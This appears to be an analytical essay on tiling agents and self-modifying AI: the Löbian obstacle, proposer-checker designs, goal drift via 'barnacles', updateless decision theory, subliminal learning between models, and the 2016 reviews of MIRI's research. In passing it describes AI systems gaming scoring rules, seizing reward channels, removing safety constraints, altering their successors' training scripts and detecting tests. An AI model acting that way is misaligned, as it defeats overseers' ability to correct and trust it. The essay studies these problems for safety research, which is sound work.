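A designer can therefore split an agent into a proposer and a checker. The proposer searches for actions, including rewrites of the agent, and may be a huge learned program that nobody understands. The checker only verifies proofs, so it can be small enough for people to inspect. The Gödel machine works this way. Its search may try candidates in any order, but only a valid proof triggers a rewrite. A bad proposer wastes time, but the checker still blocks any action that fails to meet the goal.

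With expected utility, the checker loses this protection. Suppose a program that controls a water pump is worth 60 points, and the proposer offers a new one. The new program is worth 100 points if it works and nothing if it fails. It works 97.5% of the time on a pump with a new valve, but only 10% of the time on a pump with an old one. The checker thinks there is a 20% chance that the valve is old, so it calculates

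0.8 × 97.5 + 0.2 × 10 = 80

and accepts the new program. The calculation is correct. But if the proposer knows that the valve is old, the new program is really worth 10 points, and the checker should have kept the current one.

The checker can allow for this by asking why it received the proposal. Suppose an honest proposer offers the program only when the valve is new, and a hostile one only when it is old. If h is the chance that the proposer is hostile, then

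P(old valve | proposal) = 0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8(1 − h))

The new program is then worth more than 60 points as long as h is below 75%. An expected-utility agent therefore needs only a little trust in its proposer. But it now has to judge the motives and knowledge of a large learned program, which the split was meant to make unnecessary.

A proposer can also do harm by leaving out alternatives. If it offers a program worth 80 points and omits one worth 95, the checker can't detect the omission from the offer alone. This problem doesn't arise when the goal is a sentence, because any action that makes the sentence true is good enough.

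### Barnacles

If A1 accepts any action that achieves its goal G, it may accept a successor that has other goals too. Suppose a successor writes 2 and 6 into the registers and then uses the rest of the computer's memory to calculate digits of π. A1 can check a valid proof that this successor achieves G, but the successor also pursues another goal, B, which A1 never had. Researchers call such an extra goal a barnacle.

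B could be much worse than calculating π, since G constrains only two registers. Added goals also tend to persist, because the successor now approves only agents that achieve both G and B, and one of those may add a third goal. Every proof in such a chain can be correct and every theory in it sound, so solving the Löbian obstacle would not prevent the drift. The drift is possible because A1 checks only that its successor achieves G, whatever else the successor does. A1 could add "and nothing else changes" to its goal, but even running a proof checker warms the room, so it could then hardly act at all.

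Maximizing a utility function removes some barnacles. If the successor that calculates π is worth 79 points and a clean one is worth 80, an agent that maximizes expected utility builds the clean one, while an agent that accepts anything above 70 might build either. The maximizer must still find the clean successor and notice the one-point difference. If a barnacle doesn't lower expected utility, the two successors tie, and the maximizer has no reason to reject the one with the barnacle.

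Sometimes a maximizer has a reason to adopt a new goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) imagines an alliance between an agent that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. To make their promises binding, both change their utility functions to give equal weight to the two products. If the first agent could make 100 paperclips alone but expects 120 from the alliance, its current utility function favors the change. It might want a clause that lets it change back later, but the other agent would then have less reason to trust it.

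*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes conditions under which a maximizer avoids harmful changes to itself. The agent must judge the future by its current utility function and foresee that a changed version of itself would act differently. Designers then don't need to punish self-modification, because the agent already rates a change that leads to worse actions as bad. Punishment could also discourage useful changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way. The result assumes that the agent's modifications don't affect what it observes. The paperclip agent violates this assumption because its modification leads the other agent to cooperate.

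### Are proofs about the world worth anything?

Bill Hibbard argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the certainty of proof-based agents is an illusion whenever their goals concern the world. To predict future observations from past ones, an agent has to assume prior probabilities before it has any evidence. It even has to assume that its memory is reliable to find patterns in its records. Its proofs about the world are therefore proofs about probabilities that rest on arbitrary assumptions, and Hibbard concludes that they are no more reliable than statistical calculations. He makes an exception for pure mathematics. He also thinks that seeking logical certainty makes an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently.

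The pump example supports part of this. The checker could prove that, given its prior and its evidence, the new program is worth 80 points. That theorem remains true after the checker learns that the valve is old, but the checker can no longer use it to decide what to do. Because proof is monotonic, new evidence can change the decision without invalidating the theorem, so proving the calculation correct does not restore the protection against a knowledgeable proposer.

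"No more reliable" goes too far. A proof and a statistical calculation may share a doubtful prior, but the calculation usually adds sampling error and approximations. A proof can also cover many priors at once. The new pump program is better than the current one whenever the chance of an old valve is below 3/7, or about 43%, and people who disagree about the valve can all use that theorem. The objection is also weaker for claims about what happens inside a computer chip, the setting for which Yudkowsky defended the use of logic.

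Hibbard also objects that goal sentences are brittle. An agent with the goal "do not kill any humans or allow them to be killed" may face a situation where every available action leads to a death. No action then meets the goal, and the sentence gives the agent no reason to prefer one death to a hundred, whereas a utility function still ranks the outcomes.

Hibbard's alternative to proof is to estimate the chance that an agent will depart from its design and make that chance small. His proposition that a self-modifying agent will keep its policy covers only agents that maximize expected utility exactly, evaluate future choices by repeatedly applying their own policy, never choose at random, and interact with the world only through observations and actions. Hibbard grants that the agent he proposes to build meets none of these conditions. He would therefore have the system begin by watching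 while safe substitutes act, and let it act only after its estimated errors have fallen below a set limit. Those estimates are open to the same doubts as any other statistical test.

### Handing control to another program

Researchers have proved a limited tiling result for an expected-utility agent that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences. The agent chooses between two actions, 0 and 1, every day forever. A known formula assigns a utility to each endless sequence of choices, and a long enough initial run of choices determines that utility to any desired accuracy. Each day the agent takes whichever action has the higher expected utility.

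If the agent may hand its choices to another program for a fixed number of days, such as the next ten, the theorem states that the expected gain from doing so shrinks to zero or becomes a loss in the long run. The theorem measures gains relative to what is still at stake, because later choices have less and less effect on the total. The proof begins with trust over one day and extends it a day at a time, using the inductor's trust in its own later expectations.

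The theorem assumes that the agent expects the same value from "I will do whatever I choose" as from the particular action it goes on to choose, even in imagined histories where it made different choices in the past. An inductor learns about actions by taking them, so it may be badly wrong about those it never takes, which probably include rewriting its own source code. A hostile environment can also break the assumption. If something predicts which of two actions the agent will take and rewards only the other, the agent expects no reward from doing whatever it chooses, but expects each specific action to have an even chance of being rewarded.

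The other program must also be blind, meaning that it produces a list of actions without looking at the world or the inductor's prices. The agent could simulate such a program in advance. The theorem therefore compares the agent with something simpler than itself and does not cover a successor too clever for its maker to predict.

Even so, the number of days has to stay fixed. Trust over a long period requires trust in every day, and small daily doubts accumulate just as small risks do over a long series of self-modifications. If the plan gets longer while the agent is still learning, its confidence may never grow fast enough to offset the added days. A later version's opinion also stops being a good guide for the present version if it has forgotten information the present version has. The utility formula can't represent a world in which others predict the agent and respond to the prediction,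 because it takes only actions as input.

### Agents with no wish to change themselves

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up that last problem. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong had shown that an obstacle was absent without showing that any agent tiles, and the paper sketches positive results. It also gives "trust" a new sense, in which one agent trusts another if the first would not choose to modify the second when given the opportunity. This definition doesn't mention soundness or proof, and the two may be the same agent at different times.

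Their agents follow updateless decision theory, or UDT, which the programmer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An ordinary maximizer asks which action is best given what it now knows. A UDT agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10, and on tails it pays you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

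0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45

Once the coin lands heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary maximizer refuses. If it had thought about this before the toss, it would have wanted to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays anyway, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

In one version of the theory, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, as a table that gives a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues use the term "fairness" for the assumption that rewards depend only on the agent's behaviour, not on how the agent produces it. Under this assumption, no policy that involves self-modification can be strictly better than all the others, because some other policy always produces the same behaviour without the modification. They are dissatisfied with this theorem, because an agent that has worked out its whole table in one calculation never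 has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

In the earlier version, UDT 1.0, the agent chooses each entry in the table separately and is uncertain about the rest, which is more realistic but can trap it in a worse policy. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice and forgets its first choice in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is 80% likely to be red, red has an expected value of $4 and green only $2, so it presses red. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself, so a theorem about UDT 1.0 has to exclude such traps.

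Under the main theorem's five assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action. The table describes each assumption and how a real learner compares.

| Assumption | What it requires | Could a real learner meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A change alters the response to exactly one observation and can't force further changes | No. A single training step affects a network's responses to a huge number of inputs |
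| Fine-grained fairness | Making a change is worth the same as behaving, without it, as the changed agent would | Often, if nobody rewards or punishes the agent for its code and the change doesn't affect its speed or running costs |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best later action, judged alone, is also best when it plans both actions together | In tasks where separate choices hardly affect each other, though not with complete certainty |
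| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by the UDT 1.0 rule | Not a bare language model. Perhaps nearly, for a system in which a separate program picks the option with the highest estimate |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects "whatever I find to be best" to be worth at least as much as the best option it could name now | Not in general, but it may come close after long practice at similar choices |

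The argument depends most on the last assumption. Suppose an agent will later choose between option X, which it now values at 70 points, and option Y, which it values at 50. If it fears making a mistake later, it may expect only 65 points from choosing whatever it then judges best. It would therefore expect to gain 5 points by rewriting itself now to force itself to choose X. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to expect at least 70 points from its later choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and they admit that the assumption nearly violates the Vingean principle.

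Demski and colleagues name other weaknesses. The agent has to reason about its own expectations, but probabilistic reflection isn't computable, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Under UDT, an agent does what it would have committed to at the beginning, which works badly if it knew nothing then. They suggest ways to repair this but only conjecture a full theorem. They also expect some limit on self-modification to remain even in realistic theorems about learning agents. An agent never finishes seeing the consequences of a permanent change, so it can't learn from experience whether such changes are good.

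The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. "Does not strictly prefer" allows ties, so the theorem doesn't rule out a harmless barnacle. And it shows only that the agent doesn't prefer to change itself, whereas a self-improving system needs to approve changes that make it better. The theorem's limited modifications only fix one response in advance, so they can't make the agent faster or improve how it estimates anything. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a real coding agent adding a search tool to itself.

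A later note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the most demanding assumption by letting the agent's expectation fall short by some amount ε. The agent's preference for self-modification is then at most ε, and the error does not grow through the rest of the proof. In the example with X and Y, the agent gains at most 5 points from the rewrite. For an agent that repeatedly faces the same choices, the average shortfall tends to zero as it learns.

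One version of this result requires the agent to try every combination of its ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It can learn what a self-modification is worth without carrying it out, by behaving for a while as the modified agent would. Fairness guarantees that the two are worth the same. But the combinations it must try include disastrous ones. Mistakes can also continue forever even though their average rate tends to zero. An agent that errs in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes a thousand mistakes in its first million rounds, a rate of 0.1%. The note also keeps the restriction to one response at a time and assumes that parent and successor have the same beliefs.

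### When nobody has written the goal down

An agent can use a utility function in a calculation, but a language model trained to give medical advice may have no such function. Suppose the model always tells people with serious symptoms to see a doctor, and that in its training data serious symptoms nearly always came with long descriptions. It might be responding to seriousness or to length, and its whole record fits both. If a successor gets a short message about chest pain and doesn't advise seeing a doctor, whether it has kept its parent's goal depends on which of the two the parent was responding to. If the parent responded to some mixture of them, there may be no definite answer.

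"The successor keeps the goal" could mean that it behaves as its parent did. Testers can check this by giving both models the same questions, but an improved successor should behave differently wherever its parent made mistakes. Two models can also agree on every test question and still differ on a short message about chest pain, if no tester included one.

People could instead write down what they want and compare both the parent and its successor with that description. This is easier to check and probably more useful, because the parent may have had the wrong tendency. A successor can then pass by correcting that tendency, whereas a tiling agent treats any departure from its own goal as a failure.

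Another possibility is to use Demski and colleagues' definition of trust, which requires preferences but no written goal. A laboratory could show the parent its successor's answers, let the parent edit the successor's training data, and record the changes. If the parent changes nothing important, it trusts the successor in their sense. But the result would depend on how the laboratory phrased the request, and a parent that responds to length would see nothing wrong with the answer about chest pain. The parent can also object only to differences it can see.

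That limit matters because models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers, which did not mention the animal. They trained a student model on these numbers and asked it about its favourite animal, and the student sometimes had the teacher's preference. In their experiment with owls, the small model GPT-4.1 nano named the owl about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% afterwards. Some students also took on the teacher's manner and began answers with "Purrfect!"

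Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and also in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another group found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B-it. It mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry a trace of the teacher's parameters that only a closely related model picks up. When the teacher had learned to behave badly, students trained on its numbers also gave some harmful answers, even after the numbers were filtered.

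In the tiling model, a goal reaches the next generation only if the parent approves a successor that has it. Here a preference reached the student although nobody had put it in the data, and a person or model reviewing the data would have found only numbers and missed the preference. To find it, testers would have to think of the right questions to ask the student about matters unrelated to its training.

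It is uncertain how far this applies to the training of large models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. If that is correct, training that adjusts all the parameters may not pass on traits in this way. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the LoRA explanation is harder to test on the GPT models, where Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably.

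## Does the simplified model isolate a genuine problem?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff defend their simplified model by arguing that if nobody can say how a self-improving machine should choose its successors even with unlimited computing power, nobody knows what a practical machine should approximate. They never claimed that their formal agents resembled a system with no goal sentence that proves nothing before it changes, such as a student model that acquires a preference for owls from lists of numbers.

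### Perfect chess and perfect successors

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* defends the simplified model with an analogy to chess. Knowing how to write a program that would play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from building Deep Blue. But someone who can't describe even that program, Yudkowsky writes, is confused about the rules of chess or about what playing it involves, and has no hope of building a practical chess program.

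A perfect chess program is easy to describe. It labels every finished position as a win, a loss or a draw for the player whose turn it would be, then works backwards. A position is a win if some move leads to a loss for the opponent, a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent, and otherwise a draw. Chess has far too many positions for any computer to do this, so practical programs look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Anyone who knows the full procedure can see that these estimates approximate the labels it would assign.

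In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) aim to give general intelligence the kind of foundations that Claude Shannon gave computer chess. They recount that in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe tried to show that the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton, could not be a machine. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, but no chess move, by either player, follows necessarily from the position. The Turk did hide a human player, but Poe's argument was a poor reason to think so. Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a tree of moves and countermoves resolved the difficulty, because a machine can examine every possible reply without knowing which one the opponent will choose.

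Shannon, however, started from the accepted rules of chess, which determine which positions are won and therefore whether a proposed method plays perfectly. No such rules determine when a self-improving machine has chosen its successor correctly. A medical model that corrected its parent's tendency to respond to the length of a message instead of the symptoms would fail the tiling standard, although patients would call it an improvement. Much of the 2013 paper therefore proposes rules, in the form of its three principles. One can take this as support for Yudkowsky, since lacking agreed rules is a deeper confusion than not knowing how to win. But a theorem about one set of rules may also have little to do with the standards engineers end up using.

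Unlimited computing power also affects chess and self-improvement differently. A perfect chess program has the same task as a practical one, finding a move that holds up against every reply. A self-improving machine with unlimited computing power would hardly need a smarter successor, and it could simulate any successor it was offered to see what it would do. Trusting a smarter successor is difficult because real machines have limited computing power. The tiling model keeps this difficulty only by adding the Vingean principle as a separate requirement, so solving the unlimited version is not obviously a first step towards solving the limited one.

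Practical solutions can also come before ideal ones. Engineers have trained networks to recognise faces and translate novels, although nobody can describe exactly what perfect recognition or translation would be. Soares and Fallenstein accept that applications have often come before theory, but argue on safety grounds that certain insights must come first where mistakes can kill people.

One example offered in support of idealized theory is a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a genetic algorithm had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on a circuit board into a crude radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The experiment shows that a system can pass a test through an unexpected mechanism. But ordinary electronics explains the result, and a theory of ideal oscillators would not have predicted it,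 so the example supports close inspection of learned systems at least as much as idealized theory.

### Knowing exactly what fails

Yudkowsky also counts a precisely stated failure as progress. His example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable environment that fits its observations and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build AIXI, but its definition let critics say exactly what was wrong with it. For instance, its goals can refer only to its observations, not to the world that causes them, so it would gain by seizing control of the channel that delivers its reward. Yudkowsky hoped readers would criticise the tiling agents just as precisely.

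One example he gives of knowledge gained this way is that splitting an agent into a proposer and a checker works for proof but fails for expected utility, because new information can overturn a probabilistic conclusion. That failure matters to any designer who wants a small trusted program to approve the suggestions of a large learned one, even if neither program proves anything.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) includes an email in which Yudkowsky describes how he expected such research to develop. Researchers would first recognise that a problem is open, then solve it for a machine with unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that works with the machine learning techniques of the day. He thought that the techniques people eventually use would have "very simple cores", and that a complicated solution is a sign of researchers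 "flailing around". By that standard, the elaborate constructions that let proof-based agents tile are a sign that nobody understood the problem well in 2013.

### One model among ten billion

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Jonah Sinick asked why nobody should model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. He wanted MIRI to show that its model wasn't just one of, say, 10¹⁰ that were about equally likely to match what people eventually build. Otherwise, he argued, research on it would almost certainly prove irrelevant. He compared studying AI safety without knowing what kind of AI is coming to writing about child psychology without ever having met a child. He thought it better to wait until it was clearer what advanced AI would look like, and meanwhile to help good people reach positions of influence.

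Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper on the economy too. If someone showed how one economy could build another while all prices still derived from the same fixed values, he would see it as a new perspective on how a system can change itself and keep its goal.

This reply suggests that Sinick's count is wrong because ten billion models may share a feature, and a result that depends only on that feature applies to all of them. Löb's theorem holds for any reasoner that meets its conditions, whatever its hardware or purpose. If one in twenty equally likely models contained such a reasoner judging its successors, the theorem would have a 5% chance of being relevant, however many models there were. The original theorem is still unlikely to be relevant by this measure, because language models do not clearly meet its conditions. The broader problem of judging a successor whose actions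 one cannot predict is much more likely to be relevant.

Another participant put the objection as a dilemma. Either a working AI never needs a solution to the Löbian obstacle, or its builders will find one in the course of their work. Either way, safety researchers don't have to look for it early. A defender of the research answered that people might build powerful AI without understanding how it reasons. Engineers who had never heard of proofs or probabilities might still build deep belief nets, a type of neural network prominent at the time, by trial and error. Learning about proof and probability would then help them predict what their networks would do. The dilemma leaves out what people need in order to predict how a working AI will behave.

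The answer is more convincing about probability than about proof. Statistical gates for self-modifying agents depend on theorems about probability, which people who test networks use constantly. The soundness schema has no comparable record of use with learned systems.

### The reviews of 2016

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder run jointly by GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah) to assess MIRI's work. They considered five recent results in what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design, its attempt to describe good reasoning and decision-making in general terms. The tiling paper was not among them. Four of the results concerned probabilities for mathematical statements, and the fifth, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned reflection in HOL,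 a system for checking formal proofs.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the research had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other work it might fund. It called the second judgement particularly tentative. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, although the HOL paper's external reviewer found it technically impressive. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

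Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the yearly amount under a larger two-year grant it had considered. It gave the money partly because it doubted its own assessment and partly because MIRI had drawn early attention to the problem of aligning AI with human values. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further $3.75 million over three years.

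MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and the criticisms as reasonable. It mainly answered that two of the papers that had not impressed the reviewers led directly to logical induction, which the external reviewers had not seen. This answer is partly convincing, because a logical inductor learns to trust its own later beliefs without proving anything.

The comments on the HOL paper address the Löbian obstacle most directly. One adviser thought there was a real gap in our understanding of how to apply proof to self-modifying systems, but expected no trouble for a probabilistic reasoner that judges its own reliability on the kinds of evidence people use. The adviser also shared Christiano's scepticism. Christiano's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* grants that reasoning under logical uncertainty raises open philosophical questions. Soares agreed with most of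 the adviser's points and noted that people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He thought they disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to align an AI smarter than people without a principled understanding of its reasoning.

A second adviser expected real agents to rely on heuristics, using logic only when it helps, and doubted that the obstacle would affect them. Soares replied that heuristics that approximate an unworkable method probably won't work well either. Probabilistic reflection is a counterexample, because there an approximation succeeds where exact self-knowledge is impossible. Soares's second argument was stronger. He said that anyone who designs heuristics that reason about themselves should know which kinds of self-reference are reliable. Studying why the exact version fails led researchers to discover that a small margin helps.

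The second adviser also pointed out that an agent could start with any finite number of added layers of axioms. Soares conceded that this helps in a sense, but said that MIRI treats the obstacle as a symptom and looks for the underlying fault in existing models of reasoning. It seldom chooses problems by working backwards from an imagined disaster. On this account, the value of studying the obstacle depends on what the search finds, even if the obstacle itself never causes trouble in practice.

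An adviser who reviewed a different paper preferred research on known faults in existing methods. For example, Q-learning, a common way of training programs from rewards, systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and a variant called double Q-learning corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was valuable, but thought machine learning researchers would do it without MIRI. The Q-learning fault resembles the tiling problem because Q-learning values a situation by the choices the program is expected to make later, so the overestimate amounts to too much trust in a later self. Researchers found and corrected this fault without a general theory of trust.

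### Dewey's one in ten

Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety and took part in the review. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), he estimates about a 10% chance that the research, even if highly mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for MIRI's research, and he found a simple one the most compelling. It starts from the claim that some AI systems will become so capable that people can no longer intervene. Designers without a satisfying description of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor ones could be catastrophic. Dewey accepted a good deal of this argument but doubted that MIRI's research would supply the description. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description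 of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it. AIXI came closest, but although two accomplished researchers told him that it inspired them, nobody seemed to have applied it to a real system.

Dewey thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that the theory would apply to early advanced AI, and a 20% chance that it would help significantly if little other alignment research took place. He halved the second figure because he thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. With that training, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that people had endorsed.

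This alternative works best while people can follow the steps, as A1 can when A0 hands over a finished proof. When they can't, they have to approve the system's way of reasoning in general. Dewey acknowledged that the approach might become much harder for systems far more powerful than a human, and that researchers had done very little work on this. In the comments, one reader suspected that the approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano, its main developer, replied that the approach was concrete enough to criticise, and that many of its problems would also arise for MIRI.

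Few AI researchers strongly supported the research, and Dewey also counted this against it. He admitted that such evidence can mislead, since he was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a real advance even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

In a reply under Dewey's post, Soares compared the mistakes he feared to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C. They marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security flaws. He did not expect AI code to be free of bugs or proved safe. He thought that a careful project that failed would most likely either produce no advanced AI or produce a system so plainly misaligned that its developers would not release it.

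The C example shows that an early decision can be hard to reverse. It is weaker evidence that a missing theory causes such decisions, because programmers already knew how to store the length of a text. Soares's examples of useful theory were the ideas of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which engineers use every day. Nobody can say in advance which research will be that useful, and Dewey's 10% is a judgement about the odds.

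A low estimate like this does not rule out a genuine problem. Open Philanthropy had to decide where its money would do the most good, and a funder may believe that a problem exists but expect other research to deal with it sooner.

### What remains without Löb's theorem

Fallenstein and Soares argued for this research in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). An expected utility maximizer, as theorists usually define it, evaluates building a successor by working out what the successor will do, but it cannot do this if the successor is smarter. Fallenstein and Soares turned to proof because a proof can cover all of the successor's actions at once.

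Soares and Fallenstein also argue in their research agenda for beginning early because some problems cannot safely be left to AI. A capable program could improve computer vision even if its own vision started out poor, but they would not ask an AI that has reasons to deceive its programmers to design the safeguards against deception. This concern is more practical now that models do a growing share of the work at AI laboratories. A laboratory that asks its current model how far to trust the next one needs an independent way to judge the answer.

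The case for using proof has weakened since 2015, because logical induction now offers a probabilistic alternative. Abram Demski, who has continued the research on tiling, has lost interest in the Löbian approach for similar reasons. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough and rely on constructions that are less suspicious. He would also rather show that a whole system has certain safety properties and would keep them than require the system to prove a safety condition for every action.

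Demski sees the central question as when one agent can justifiably trust another. This matters even for an AI that nobody intends to let modify itself. If the AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its makers are in effect fighting it and must keep denying it the chance. Demski hopes that people will eventually be able to use the theory to work out when they can trust an AI. He concedes that researchers might fully explain how one AI with precisely specified values can trust another and still learn little about when people can trust an AI. He also concedes that the theory is far from offering practical advice that isn't obvious.

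It is hard to deny that this question is real, since laboratories have to decide whether to trust each new model. But it is much broader than the one that arises from Löb's theorem. Nearly all safety research helps to answer it, including the testing and monitoring that the tiling model leaves out.

One of Demski's readers suggested avoiding the hardest part by keeping the top-level learning algorithm fixed, although the system it trains could become very capable. AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human Go players, has this structure. People wrote its search procedure and training algorithm, and its networks learned to judge positions. The reader expected it to be easier to prove, or at least argue convincingly, that such a system has desirable properties.

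Demski objected that a fixed algorithm can produce a network containing processes with their own goals and views about self-improvement, and that nobody knows how to rule this out. Designers also cannot rely on what the algorithm would produce in the long run, because interesting learning systems take too long to reach that point. The reader thought a good enough guarantee would address this danger by showing that no part of the system could begin to rewrite the whole.

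Whether the trained part of a system could plausibly change the training process depends on what that part can do. AlphaGo's networks only evaluate positions and suggest moves, so even a network that had a goal would have no way to change the training algorithm. A coding agent with access to the scripts that will train its successor could change them, or start a new training run on another computer. A fixed top level helps only if the system cannot get around it, and the looser rule for internal changes in the tiling model failed because of the same difficulty.

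### Tiling as an experiment

In June 2026 *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposed research on language models that keep learning after release. One paragraph of the post recommends theoretical work on whether an agent's values stay stable, and names tiling agents, Vingean reflection and logical induction as earlier examples. Most of the other proposals are for experiments, tests and safer designs.

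One experiment resembles tiling closely. Researchers give a model a short list of principles, called a constitution, and ask it to make whatever changes it wants. They give the revised list to a fresh copy and repeat the process until the copies consistently decline to change anything. If R(c) is the list that a model returns when it receives the list c, the researchers are looking for a list with

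R(c) = c

Each copy then passes on the principles it received, the way a tiling agent passes on its goal. The experiment doesn't require axioms or a written utility function, and researchers could run it on existing models.

A stable list would be weaker evidence than a tiling theorem. The copies may leave the list unchanged because of how the researchers phrased the request, and a bad list can be as stable as a good one. A model can also endorse principles it doesn't follow. The post suggests a stronger test in which researchers train the constitution into the model, ask it to revise the constitution, and train it on its own reasoning about the revisions. That would test whether the model's values survive a change to its parameters, although people would still choose the training method.

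The post also favours systems that store what they learn as text people can read and edit, and systems whose updates people can reverse. These measures make it less important to know in advance whether a changed model deserves trust, as long as people notice a bad change in time.

### Will the obstacle stop AI, endanger it or expose a gap?

People who say that the obstacle is real, or that it isn't, may mean quite different things. One possible claim is a forecast that AI will not improve itself, because no system could approve a successor as strong as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff denied this, and a defender in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* said nobody had claimed that building an artificial general intelligence requires solving the Löb problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine already counts against the forecast, since it adopts changes without proving anything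 about them.

The nearest recent argument, in Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), has a different basis. Salib argues that AIs able to improve themselves will likely fear more capable systems, including those their own self-improvement would create, and will therefore avoid self-improvement. The reasons are mostly the familiar ones for people to fear advanced AI. Salib allows that some AIs might not recognise the danger and that others might solve the alignment problem for themselves. A system that understood the danger, had not solved the alignment problem and improved itself anyway would count against the claim. A system may also improve itself through better tools, more knowledge or additional copies, and so may never have to decide whether to build a more capable rival.

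Soares and Yudkowsky hold a version of a second claim, that self-improvement will be unsafe. They attribute the danger to a poor understanding of reasoning in general, and don't predict that Löb's theorem will cause any particular accident. In his 2016 comments, Soares worries more specifically that a safeguard may disappear if it depends on an irrational feature of an advanced system's thinking, because the system has reasons to correct such features. For example, an agent that obeys its overseers only because it overestimates their knowledge would stop obeying once it corrected the estimate.

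Dewey thinks other research can handle most of the danger. He also expects some informative failures to appear while systems are still too weak to do great harm, though he accepts that a few kinds may appear only in very capable ones. There would be strong evidence against the second claim if a long series of systems helped choose their own successors, became much more capable and kept the intended goals without a theory of the kind MIRI wanted. Small edits to coding tools would not provide such evidence, because they involve no comparable increase in capability. The claim would gain support if a system approved a harmful successor because it wrongly trusted reasoning like its own. The agent that deleted its markers to get a perfect score isn't an example of this, because the fault lay in the scoring rule.

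The third claim is that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a limited reasoner can trust a more capable one, and that Löb's theorem helped expose this gap. Fallenstein, Soares and Demski hold this view. Christiano and the first adviser accept parts of it, but doubt that the gap will matter much for practical AI. The claim would no longer hold if a theory told a limited agent when to rely on a smarter one. It would also fail if the difficulty affected only proof, and ordinary methods for weighing evidence already dealt with every case of trust that a real agent meets.

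A critic can also accept that the theory has a gap but deny that engineers need to fill it. People trusted doctors and ships' captains long before anyone wrote down a theory of trust. They could rely on track records, other experts and a rough idea of what doctors and captains want. This is reassuring only to the extent that such methods still work for a successor that its makers cannot predict and that may recognise when they are testing it.
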